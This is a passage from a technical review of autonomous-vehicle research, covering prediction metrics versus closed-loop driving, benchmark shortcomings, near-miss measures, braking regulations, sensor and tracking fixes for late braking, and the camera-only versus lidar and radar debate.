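All of these scores come from recordings, so the other vehicles move the same way whatever the software outputs. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether prediction error on recordings indicates how well a car drives.

They put eight predictors into a simulated car, ranging from simple extrapolation at constant speed to neural networks, and paired each with two planners. RVO, the simpler planner, treats the forecast as certain and plans only a short way ahead. DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for how other road users respond. The planners controlled only speed, while a separate method steered the car along a 50 m route through simulated traffic. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment. They had trained the predictors on scenes from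 the same simulator, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain a poor result.

The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For safety, the researchers counted how often another road user came within 1 m, because DESPOT rarely collided.

Average displacement error on the recorded scenes did not correlate significantly with the driving score. A perfect relationship would give a correlation of −1, since lower error should mean better driving. Tran and colleagues report a total gap of 1.00 for RVO and 1.65 for DESPOT. If that gap is the distance from −1, the correlations were about 0 and +0.65. A correlation of +0.65 would mean that worse forecasts went with better driving, but with only eight predictors it could easily arise by chance.

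They then changed how they measured the error and recorded how far each change closed the gap.

| Change in how the error is measured | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it while the predictor is driving the car | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score the best of several predicted paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only road users that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Include road users with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
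| Total gap | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The contributions overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Measuring the error while the predictor was in use contributed the most. If a predictor makes the car hesitate, the surrounding traffic behaves differently, and a recording doesn't capture that change. Counting only the relevant road users helped much less, which suggests that weighting errors by their influence on the plan solves a smaller part of the problem.

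Computing time also affected the driving scores. The table shows some of the scores with DESPOT, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed to give the planner 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Computing time | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
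| HiVT, a larger neural network | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, simple extrapolation beat every neural network. This is largely due to the DESPOT planner, which needs many predictions for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it little time to search for a good plan. The RVO planner predicts once per step, and its results didn't depend on the time allowed. The experiment is three years old, gave the planners perfect information about other road users, and tested driving at close quarters rather than at highway speed.

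### What later work confirms and disputes

Bouzidi and colleagues confirm that lower prediction error on recordings doesn't always bring better driving. They shrank three neural predictors and found that some of the small versions drove as well as the originals or better. The largest cut was 86 per cent, from 65.2 million parameters to 9.3 million. The top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard differ by less than 15 cm in prediction error.

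In their simulator, the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and did not react to the ego vehicle, so reactions from surrounding traffic can't be the whole reason that error on recorded data is a poor guide to driving. Bouzidi and colleagues found that keeping forecasts consistent from one moment to the next was critical, whereas Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving. The choice of planner may explain the difference, because a planner that follows a single path has to replan whenever that path jumps.

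*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) is more favourable to open-loop tests. It compares planners' published results on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with results on Bench2Drive, where the car drives in simulation. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the eight methods with complete scores on both. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 experiment, because NAVSIM scores the planned path on measures such as progress and collisions, rather than measuring how far a forecast was from what happened.

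NAVSIM's collision score, the part of its score closest to late braking, had a correlation of 0.45 with closed-loop driving, compared with 0.83 for its progress score. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.45 can't be distinguished from zero. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving system and found that better open-loop scores for collisions and time to collision went with worse closed-loop driving. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car. Twenty versions of one system probably differ little from one another, so the finding may not hold between systems.

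### Passing a simulated test by keeping far back

Closed-loop tests avoid the problem of fixed recordings, but a car can pass them for reasons unrelated to prompt braking. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, as a Level 4 system in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

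In the car-following test, the ego vehicle first stops behind a stationary lead vehicle. The lead vehicle then pulls away, holds a steady speed and brakes to a halt at a rate between 0.3 and 7 m/s². None of the 120 runs (40 versions, three runs each) ended in a collision.

| Phase | Measurement | Result | Top of the range classed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle pulls away | Delay before the ego vehicle follows | 1.9–2.9 s | 2.0 s |
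| Lead vehicle holds its speed | Shortest time gap | 5.5–9.4 s, median 8.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Lead vehicle stops | Gap when the ego vehicle starts to brake | 17–60 m, median 41 m | 10 m |
| Both have stopped | Final gap | 7.4–7.8 m | 3 m |

A car can brake late by up to about its time gap without crashing, so even in the run with the shortest gap, the car could have braked about five seconds late. The tracking faults described earlier delay braking by a tenth of a second to about a second, so none of them would have caused a crash here.

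The simulation also couldn't produce such faults, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the planner the true positions of other road users. The clean record shows that the planner keeps its distance when it has perfect information, but not how the car would behave with a lagging track or at a normal gap. The car's top speed in this test was only 8.3 m/s (19 mph).

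Keeping so far back also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. At 8.3 m/s, one lane carries roughly 400 cars an hour with a gap of 8.5 s, against about 1,400 with a gap of 2 s. On a real road, other drivers would move into the space, and each one would leave the car with a much shorter gap than in the test. Closed-loop benchmarks can discourage this by penalising slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found that methods which put safety far ahead of progress ranked high on NAVSIM but did worse on Bench2Drive, where they ran out of time or lost points for driving slowly. A more direct remedy would be to add increasing delay to the car's braking until it crashes, and report how much delay it could tolerate.

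Autoware's caution did not prevent collisions in other situations. It avoided every collision in only 6 of the 14 skills tested, and it hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of runs. In a second test, the car drove laps through simulated traffic and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Some of these crashes were rear-end collisions.

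The second test makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then corrects for this when estimating the crash rate. If a dangerous cut-in is 100 times as frequent as in real traffic, a crash that follows counts as one hundredth of a crash. With this method, about 3,500 laps were enough to estimate the rate. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model of human drivers, but the simulated human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles was close to the real figure of 3.00.

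The laps also revealed a prediction error that causes needless stops. While turning left on a green light, the car stopped for a vehicle approaching from the side, although that vehicle had a red light. The predictor does not take traffic lights into account, so it predicted that the other vehicle would drive on. A following driver who also sees the green light has no reason to expect the car to stop.

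As a first step towards road testing, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving was tested on the real track at 20 mph with robot-driven dummies. This test did include the car's own perception. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but they involved a car turning left and a child crossing the road, and none had a lead vehicle.

### Measuring near misses

Crashes are too rare for engineers to measure the effect of most software changes by counting them, so they also use surrogate measures, which estimate crash risk from encounters that end safely. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) groups these by whether they measure time, distance, deceleration or energy. The most familiar is time to collision. A modified version includes acceleration, and another measure gives the steady braking the car would need to avoid a crash.

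The table applies all three to the first worked example, in which both cars travel at 20 m/s, 25 m apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². Each row gives the values if the ego vehicle has not yet started to brake.

| Time since the lead vehicle began braking | Time to collision | Modified time to collision | Braking the ego vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Infinite | 2.9 s | 3.4 m/s² |
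| 0.5 s | 8.1 s | 2.4 s | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 1.9 s | 5.2 m/s² |
| 1.25 s | 2.7 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 7.1 m/s² |

The last column is the best measure of late braking because it rises steadily with the delay and engineers can compare it directly with the deceleration the brakes can deliver. If two cars both stop without contact, but one had to brake at 3.5 m/s² and the other at 5.9 m/s², the second had almost no margin left.

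Ordinary time to collision also assumes that both vehicles travel along one line, so it misses sideswipes. A two-dimensional version calculates when the vehicles would meet lengthwise and checks whether they would also overlap sideways then. It also calculates when they would meet sideways, checks for lengthwise overlap, and takes the earlier of the two times. The existing two-dimensional formula assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction, which fails for a lorry whose trailer is at an angle to its tractor. Behera and colleagues calculate separate times for the tractor and the trailer, each with its own heading.

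In 30 simulated cut-ins by a lorry, the new measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, against 7 of 15 for the existing formula, and did about as well as existing measures on rear-end collisions. The sample is small, and the simulator supplied exact positions. The approach would suit a case like Cruise's collision with the articulated bus, because it gives the rear section its own time to collision. It would still need that section's measured speed, which Cruise's software had overridden.

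Errors in a car's tracks carry over into the surrogate measures calculated from them, such as time to collision. If the car's own log has no track for a stopped vehicle, time to collision can't be calculated for that vehicle, and the encounter looks safe. To find tracking faults, engineers have to calculate the measures from separate data, such as hand-made labels or a second set of sensors.

### Track tests and legal limits

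Track tests check the whole car, from sensors to brakes. According to the NTSB, the main US and European test programmes all use three rear-end situations: a stopped vehicle, a slower one, and a lead vehicle that brakes. The table shows the highest speeds at which cars are tested against the stopped vehicle. The last column gives the distance a car needs to stop from that speed at 1 g, with 0.2 s for the brakes to build up.

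| Programme or rule | Highest speed for automatic braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| US government ratings (NCAP), when Ford built the cars that crashed | 25 mph | 9 m |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), before 2025 | 25 mph | 9 m |
| IIHS, protocol of April 2025 | 43 mph | 23 m |
| Euro NCAP, the European ratings programme | 50 mph | 30 m |
| US federal standard (FMVSS 127), full avoidance | 62 mph | 45 m |

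The Ford Mach-E did well in all three ratings programmes, but both fatal crashes happened at more than 70 mph, far above the test speeds. To pass a test at 25 mph, a car has to recognise a stopped vehicle from at least about 9 m away. At 62 mph, it has to do so from five times as far, where the vehicle appears a fifth as wide in the camera image.

Euro NCAP also tests cut-outs with adaptive cruise control running, at up to 56 mph. The lead vehicle moves away and reveals another moving vehicle, with a time to collision of two or three seconds. If the revealed vehicle were stationary, a car two seconds away at 56 mph would have 50 m to stop. Stopping at 1 g takes about 37 m, so the car would have half a second to respond.

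FMVSS 127, the federal rule described at the start, applies in darkness as well as daylight. It requires cars to avoid all contact at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, it requires only that the brakes activate and sets no minimum speed reduction.

The NTSB used this rule to estimate that earlier braking would have cut the San Antonio impact speed to about 39 mph. A car travelling at 62 mph must start braking 146 ft (44.5 m) away to just avoid a stopped vehicle, and the agency assumed that a car travelling at 74 mph would start braking at the same distance. The estimate also assumes braking at 1 g, a short time for the brakes to build up, a dry and level road, and a system that recognises the vehicle from as far away at 74 mph as at 62 mph.

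The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the car braked at 6 m/s² from the same point, it would hit at about 57 mph. If it braked at 1 g from half the distance, it would hit at about 63 mph and still comply with the rule, because its brakes had activated. The agency calls the benefit above 62 mph speculative.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, instead compares the system with a model driver. The system should avoid any crash that a competent and careful human would avoid. In one version of the model, the driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, a total delay of 1.15 s, and then needs 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). In the worked example above, the model driver would stop about 3 m behind the lead vehicle, so an automated car that hit it would fail.

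For cut-ins the regulation is stricter. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane, the time to collision is greater than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time to collision at which immediate braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact, so the second term is the response delay the regulation allows. At ten scans a second, the simple tracker of Weng and colleagues needs 0.3 s just to confirm a new track. However, the regulation also requires that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, which gives the car time to start tracking early.

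### Emergency braking on real roads

Crash records show that automatic emergency braking prevents collisions outside the test track. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported that the technology cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for model years 2021 to 2023.

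Studies of this kind have no reliable record of how far each car was driven, so they often compare crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead with crashes in which it was hit from behind. Emergency braking should affect only the first group. False braking can bias this comparison by causing more crashes of the second kind. If needless stops made equipped cars 5 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, a measured reduction of 52 per cent in crashes into the vehicle ahead would correspond to a true reduction of about 50 per cent. The bias is therefore small unless false braking is common.

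Emergency braking has a large benefit in cars that people drive, and the benefit seems to have grown as the systems improved, but about half of the crashes still happen even with the newer systems. We can't use this result to judge how well a driverless system brakes, because emergency braking in these cars is a backup to the driver. Police reports also don't include the car's tracking data or the moment its brakes engaged, so we can't use them to distinguish cars that braked half a second late from those that never detected the vehicle ahead.

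## Which changes to sensing and tracking are reported to help?

Researchers have proposed a fix for nearly every fault that delays braking. Most report better detection or tracking scores, and hardly any measure whether a car would brake sooner. Without a braking result, the best guide to a change's value is how much time it could save.

### Stopped vehicles

Ford's cruise control ignored stopped vehicles at high speed partly because its software can mistake signs and overpasses for them. Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, should reduce this confusion because it measures height. A radar finds the direction of an echo from small differences in when it reaches each of several antennas. If the antennas are spread vertically as well as horizontally, the radar can measure each echo's distance, horizontal and vertical angles, and closing speed, according to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for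 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

The sensor has to measure vertical angle precisely. An overpass 4.5 m above the rear of a stopped car is 3.8 degrees from it when seen from 67 m, the distance needed for a gentle stop from 45 mph. From 186 m, the distance needed for a gentle stop from 75 mph, the two are only 1.4 degrees apart.

*Horizon3D* (Bang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combined imaging radar with cameras. Its network picks out likely object positions in both kinds of data and gathers evidence only around them, which saves computing time at long range. It was tested on TruckScenes, a set of 747 scenes recorded from a lorry, with objects scored up to 150 m away. Its mean average precision was 24.1 per cent, against 22.5 per cent for SpaRC, the best earlier method using the same two sensors. The average speed error fell from 0.61 to 0.56 m/s. Between 100 and 150 m, a version with a smaller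 image network scored only 8.9 per cent, though this was still above the 7.4 per cent of an older method, BEVFusion.

These are detection scores, and they mix stopped and moving objects. Bang and colleagues didn't test the network without the height measurement, so the results don't show how much height helps with stopped cars. The radar still depends heavily on the camera. From single frames, radar scored 12.8 per cent alone and 20.3 per cent with the camera. A car like the Philadelphia Ford, whose camera software reported no threat, would lose much of this benefit.

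Imaging radar also produces false detections. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists strong clutter from road surfaces, guardrails and nearby vehicles, and ghost detections that appear when an echo bounces off something on its way back. *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) found that radar often confused cars with motorcycles in traffic recorded from the roadside. Misclassifying an object can lead to a wrong forecast of its path, as it did in Tempe.

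Another option is a lidar that measures speed directly. Ordinary lidar times separate pulses. Frequency-modulated (FMCW) lidar sends out a beam whose frequency changes steadily, then compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light. This gives both the distance to each point and its speed along the line of sight from a single scan. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) provides 575 ten-second recordings from such sensors, with labels out to 400 m. Most of the team works for Aeva, which makes the sensors.

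Four detection networks were each trained with and without the speed reading. For stopped and moving vehicles together, the speed reading changed average precision by only −0.01 to +0.02 within 100 m. It added 0.04 to 0.08 between 100 and 200 m, where much highway braking has to begin, and 0.20 to 0.24 beyond 200 m. Part of the gain beyond 200 m comes from moving vehicles, which benefited more than stopped ones.

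The speed reading helps less with stopped vehicles. Once the software subtracts the ego vehicle's own motion, a stopped car's speed is zero, like that of the road and signs around it, so the network has to recognise the car by its shape. Lidar has an advantage over radar here because it returns at least a hundred times as many points.

Narasimhan and colleagues also built a detector that uses no neural network and discards every point moving slower than 0.7 m/s. It scored 0.61 on moving vehicles within 100 m but only 0.23 on all vehicles. A car that relied on it would ignore stopped vehicles, much as Ford's cruise control did at high speed.

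### Late track starts

A tracker that waits 0.3 s to confirm a new vehicle does little harm if it detects the vehicle early enough. At 75 mph, detecting a stopped car at 250 m instead of 150 m gives the software three more seconds to respond. Longer range helps much less in a cut-out or cut-in, because the vehicle first appears at close range.

Current networks perform poorly at long range. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) recorded highway driving in eight US states from a lorry and labelled objects up to 400 m away. Many of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, which develops driverless lorries. They retrained existing networks on this data. A network using lidar scored 30.1 per cent within 50 m and 22.3 per cent between 150 and 250 m. The best of three trackers reached an AMOTA of 13.0 per cent and found only about a fifth of the labelled objects. The best trackers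 on nuScenes reach nearly 78 per cent, so nuScenes scores are little guide to performance on highways.

Software can also combine several frames that are each too weak to be convincing alone. A vehicle 300 m away returns about 13 lidar points per scan, so five scans give about 65. The software has to shift the older points to allow for the vehicle's own motion, or they smear. Bang and colleagues combine up to eight past frames, which raised their network's mean average precision from 20.3 to 23.6 per cent. In one part of the network, correcting for each object's speed accounted for 1.4 percentage points.

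Merging frames takes time when a vehicle has just come into view, because earlier scans don't contain it. At ten scans a second, five scans take half a second, and a car at 60 mph covers 13 m in that time. Results from Narasimhan and colleagues for moving vehicles 200 to 400 m away show that a direct speed reading can replace much of this scan history.

| Detection network | One scan | One scan with speed | Five scans without speed |
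|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DSVT | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| VoxelNeXt | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| TransFusion | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

With the speed reading, one scan did at least as well as five scans without it. For a newly visible vehicle, that could save up to 0.4 s, or 8 m of travel at 20 m/s. This estimate is based on scan timing and was not measured in a braking test. It applies to moving vehicles, and the saving would be smaller for a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead changes lanes.

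*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) retrained SparseDrive, a network that detects, tracks, predicts and plans, with a penalty that gives most weight to the parts of each vehicle nearest the ego vehicle. It measures detection, tracking and how often the planned path would collide with vehicles in nuScenes recordings. In one example, when a vehicle cut in, the retrained network planned to slow down earlier than the original did. The timing of the planned slowdown is closer to a measure of response delay than a tracking score is, but this is a single example from a recording, where the other vehicles can't react.

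### Lost and swapped tracks

A simple tracker deletes a track after a fixed number of missed detections. *IMM-MOT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each track by the share of frames in which it matched a detection, giving more weight to recent frames. A lead vehicle that the detector finds only in every second frame then keeps its track and speed history.

On the nuScenes validation scenes, this rule cut missed car positions from 9,177 to 7,849, while the number of false ones barely changed. Across all types of object, identity switches, where the tracker confuses one object with another, rose from 232 to 319. The gain was measured only with tracking scores.

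Joint networks detect vehicles and match them between frames together. Stratil and colleagues describe three families of these networks. In one, the network represents each tracked vehicle by a list of numbers, called a query, that holds learned information about the vehicle's appearance and position. The network uses this query to find the same vehicle in the next frame, and uses other queries to find new vehicles.

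Such networks can be slow to notice new vehicles. In training, nearly every vehicle already has a track, so the network learns to give low confidence to almost anything new. Cheong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, changed the training of a lidar network in two ways to fix this:

- They sometimes delete a track on purpose, so that the network has to find the vehicle again.
- They let a leftover query, one that isn't following any vehicle, take over a vehicle without a track. Earlier training methods allowed only the new-vehicle queries to do this.

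On the nuScenes test scenes, AMOTA was 65.0 per cent, compared with 57.4 for JDT3D, an earlier joint network for lidar. Missed positions fell by 26 per cent, from 29,919 to 22,073. When each change was tested alone on the validation scenes, reusing leftover queries cut misses from 26,490 to 17,331 and identity switches from 1,448 to 165, while deleting tracks made almost no difference.

Late starts remain a problem, though. After both changes, the network's average confidence was 0.31 for new vehicles and 0.56 for those it was already tracking. If a car acts only on confident tracks, it will still react later to a vehicle that has just appeared.

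Cheong and colleagues also compared the joint network with a version that detects first and matches afterwards. The separate version had a higher AMOTA, 70.2 against 68.8 per cent, but it missed more vehicles and made 671 identity switches against the joint network's 163. The joint network would probably be better for following a braking lead vehicle, since each switch can erase the record of that vehicle's braking, but nobody has tested this in a driving car.

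Some networks leave out tracking, so they cannot swap the tracks of two vehicles. *ForeSight* (2025) detects vehicles from camera images and forecasts their paths in one network, passing information between the two tasks from frame to frame. It reports leading detection results on nuScenes, but no measure of braking.

### Speed estimates that lag

A constant-speed filter lags behind a braking vehicle by about a quarter of a second with typical settings. A filter that estimates acceleration all the time follows braking better but is noisier when the traffic is steady. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore run four filters side by side for each vehicle. One assumes constant speed, one constant acceleration, and the other two add turning to each of these. After each detection, the tracker recalculates how probable each assumption is:

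new probability of model i = cᵢΛᵢ / Σ cⱼΛⱼ

Λᵢ measures how well model i predicted the latest position. cᵢ is the model's previous probability, adjusted for the chance that the vehicle has changed its behaviour. The tracker then blends the four predictions according to these probabilities.

Suppose there are only two models, constant speed with a probability of 90 per cent and acceleration with 10 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance at each step that the vehicle switches from one to the other. If each new detection fits the acceleration model four times as well as the constant-speed model, the probability of acceleration rises to 39 per cent after one detection, 73 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

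When braking starts, however, the detections show less clearly which model fits. After 0.3 s of braking at 6 m/s², the lead vehicle is only 0.27 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. If position readings have a typical error of 0.5 m, the tracker can't yet tell braking from constant speed. But the vehicle has already slowed by 1.8 m/s, which a direct speed reading with a typical error of 1 m/s would probably show. Narasimhan and colleagues assume these two error sizes in their tracker. So switching models can shorten the lag, but a sensor that measures speed directly shortens it more.

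The measured gain from switching is small. On the nuScenes validation scenes, AMOTA rose from 73.1 per cent for Poly-MOT, the tracker the method builds on, to 73.6 per cent. Bicycles gained 1.8 points and cars only 0.1. However, a shorter lag in the speed estimates would hardly change AMOTA, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues published no speed errors or braking times, so the experiment doesn't show how much sooner a car would brake.

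Narasimhan and colleagues found that CenterPoint's average speed error for moving vehicles fell from 9.9 to 3.7 m/s when a single scan included the speed reading, but fell further, to 1.9 m/s, with five scans and no speed reading. The hand-written detector, which calculates speed directly from the readings, had an error of 1.0 m/s on the vehicles it found, so the networks evidently made poor use of the speed data. The sensor also cannot measure movement across its line of sight, which matters little for a lead vehicle straight ahead but more for one cutting in from the side.

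Brake lights can warn of braking before the car has slowed measurably. In the running example, a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² takes 0.33 s to lose 2 m/s, and a typical filter takes another 0.25 s to show the loss in its estimate. If the software detected the lights within 0.1 s, it could respond almost half a second sooner. At 20 m/s, a car travels nearly 10 m in that time.

*TLD* (2024) provides 152,690 images for training software to recognize brake and turn lights. Its method tracks each vehicle through a sequence of images, classifies its lights, and then cleans up the results across the sequence. If the tracker loses a vehicle or confuses it with another, the brake-light signal can also be lost.

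*NaviDriveVLM* (2026) uses language models that can interpret images to plan a path and explain it in words. On nuScenes, its planned positions were on average 0.46 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.60 m for a single model doing both jobs. In one published example, its explanation for continuing to slow is that the brake lights of the car ahead are lit, but the automated car was already slowing. Neither this example nor a path error averaged over ordinary driving can show whether the lights made it react sooner.

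*DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests whether a model watching a driving video alerts the user to events the user has asked about, such as the lead vehicle braking. It does not test whether the model can operate the brakes.

Brake lights show that the driver has pressed the pedal but not how hard. Drivers often brake lightly, so an automated car that braked hard every time it detected brake lights ahead would surprise the driver behind. It would be more sensible to use the lights to raise the probability of the braking model in a switching filter, so that the filter gives more weight to the first readings of a falling speed.

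### Price, computing time, weather and false detections

None of these papers gives sensor prices, but Bang and colleagues cite the high cost of buying and maintaining lidar, and its weakness in bad weather, as reasons to use radar and cameras. The other changes mostly need more computing.

| Change | New sensor cost | Computing time | Bad weather | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging radar with cameras | Low | 0.12 s per frame on one graphics card | Affects the camera far more than the radar | Clutter and ghost reflections |
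| Speed-measuring lidar | High | Lower than merging five scans | Little loss in Aeva's fog example, with no score given | Slow objects can look like background |
| Merging several frames | None | More memory, and up to 0.5 s to build up evidence | Same as the sensors used | Smearing if the speed estimate is wrong |
| Joint detection and tracking | None | 0.34 s per scan for SCATR | Same as the sensors used | 26 per cent more than JDT3D |
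| Switching motion models | None | Four simple filters per vehicle instead of one | Same as the sensors used | Almost unchanged |
| Reading brake lights | None if the car has a camera | One extra classifier | Glare, fog and dirt hide the lights | Lights also come on for gentle braking |

SCATR's computing time is longer than the 0.3 s confirmation wait of a simple tracker. Cheong and colleagues measured it on an old data-centre chip, and a newer one would be faster, but a car has less computing power available than a laboratory. The radar and camera network of Bang and colleagues took about half as long per frame as BEVFusion and used half the memory. *QSRadar* (2026) also aims to save computing time, for long-range driving by lorries, by selecting raw radar points separately for each object instead of processing the whole scene.

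### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021. It argues that cameras and driving data from its fleet are enough for automated driving, and Elon Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, 2026). Tesla's millions of cars on the road provide far more examples of rare events than a small test fleet could. Cameras are also cheap, and using only one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between different kinds. Such a conflict probably occurred in Ford's Philadelphia crash.

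Sterling Anderson, General Motors' chief product officer, ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016. IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026) reports Anderson's view that physics makes a camera-only system bound to fail in some situations, because cameras can't see through dense fog or measure speed instantaneously. Anderson also argued that radar costs too little to justify removing it, and that training cameras alongside lidar improves the vision software faster. General Motors plans to sell a system with cameras, radar and lidar in 2028, so Anderson has a commercial interest in the argument, as Tesla does in defending a camera-only system.

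Musk was less firmly opposed to radar in 2021 than he later became. IT之家 reports that he told the news site Electrek that high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. Several high-resolution radars are now on sale. Former employees have said that Tesla engineers urged Musk to keep radar.

Waymo's chief executive says that camera-only systems can't support fully autonomous driving, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while Tesla's robotaxis have eight cameras, according to *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. The piece also lists oncoming headlights and mud on the lens as everyday problems for cameras. Taken literally, the Waymo claim is too strong, because Tesla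 is putting the camera-only Cybercab into driverless service in Austin, though this doesn't show how safely such cars drive.

In the opinion piece *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, Castillo (2026) argues as an owner that cameras have improved enough for the carmaker Rivian to drop the lidar it plans to offer in 2027. The piece does not report a test.

Two of the data sets described above allow a direct comparison. The first three rows give mean average precision for detection.

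| Test | Cameras only | Lidar only | Cameras with a second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruckDrive, within 50 m | 35.5% | 30.1% | 32.3% (lidar) |
| TruckDrive, 150 to 250 m | 0.3% | 22.3% | 22.7% (lidar) |
| TruckScenes, up to 150 m | 10.7% | 22.6% | 24.1% (radar) |
| TruckScenes, average speed error | 1.35 m/s | 3.03 m/s | 0.56 m/s (radar) |

Cameras did best at short range, which supports Tesla's case for relying on them on city streets, but the camera-only network detected almost nothing at the distances needed for a gentle stop from highway speed. Radar reduced the speed error by more than half, while ordinary lidar estimated speed less accurately than cameras did.

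The long-range failure comes partly from cameras being poor at judging distance, even though they can pick out many distant vehicles. On TruckDrive, the best network scored 43 per cent between 150 and 250 m in flat images, where it did not have to judge distance. At that range, even the best network using a pair of cameras misjudged distances by 20 m on average.

Limited computing power makes this worse. Ghilotti and colleagues report that the camera networks had to shrink the images threefold. In one of their full-size images, a car 186 m away is about 38 pixels wide. If the ego vehicle approaches at 75 mph, the car's image widens by about 0.7 pixels every tenth of a second. In the shrunken image it widens by only about 0.2 pixels, which gives the software much less information about how fast the gap is closing. A more powerful computer could recover some of that detail.

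These are research networks trained on about 140,000 frames or fewer, whereas Tesla can draw on data from millions of cars. The tests therefore don't measure how well Tesla's software works, but they do show that radar provides the information that is hardest to estimate from camera images, at little extra cost. For stopped vehicles at highway speed, the evidence favours adding a second sensor, provided the software can act on what that sensor detects.

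## Which changes to prediction and braking rules are reported to help?

Even when a car tracks the lead vehicle perfectly, its planner depends on a forecast of what that vehicle will do next. Researchers have tried to improve the forecast, and they have designed braking rules that still work when it is wrong. Better forecasts mainly require more data and computing power, while the braking rules lead to longer gaps, more needless braking, or both.

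### Forecasting vehicles together

Many predictors forecast each vehicle separately. With two cars in line ahead of the ego vehicle, such a predictor might give each a 5 per cent chance of braking hard in the next few seconds, but it would not capture that the nearer driver brakes when the car in front does. The planner then can't work out what the nearer car will do if the farther one brakes.

A joint predictor forecasts whole combinations. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe one from Waymo that covers eight road users and divides the next 11 seconds into half-second steps. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible small movements of each road user:

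p(all movements at step t) = p(movement of user 1 | everyone's earlier movements) × … × p(movement of user 8 | everyone's earlier movements)

These probabilities also depend on the road, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of driving. At each step, the software draws one movement for each road user. One pass through all the steps gives one possible future for the whole scene, and many passes show how often the lead vehicle stops. If the car ahead of the lead vehicle brakes in one step, the lead vehicle can respond in the next, so the network can forecast the lead vehicle's braking before it begins. This helps only if the ego vehicle's sensors can detect that car.

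### Larger networks and more data

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions of this predictor, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing for training. The most efficient networks had about one fiftieth as many parameters as a language model trained with the same amount of computing. Smaller networks run faster in a car, which can shorten its response delay.

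The gains shrink with scale, and the best-fitting curve levels off at a minimum error. The researchers suspect that this minimum comes from the limited amount of data, overlap between training examples, and the simple scene description given to the predictor.

To test whether lower prediction error meant better driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each network to plan the ego vehicle's path, then ran it in 30-second simulated scenes where some vehicles replayed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenes fell as training computing rose. Earlier comparisons found little relation between prediction error and driving, so this is better evidence that lowering the error helps. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared networks of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale. The difference in design doesn't explain every earlier result,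 because Bouzidi and colleagues shrank individual predictors and some of the small versions drove just as well.

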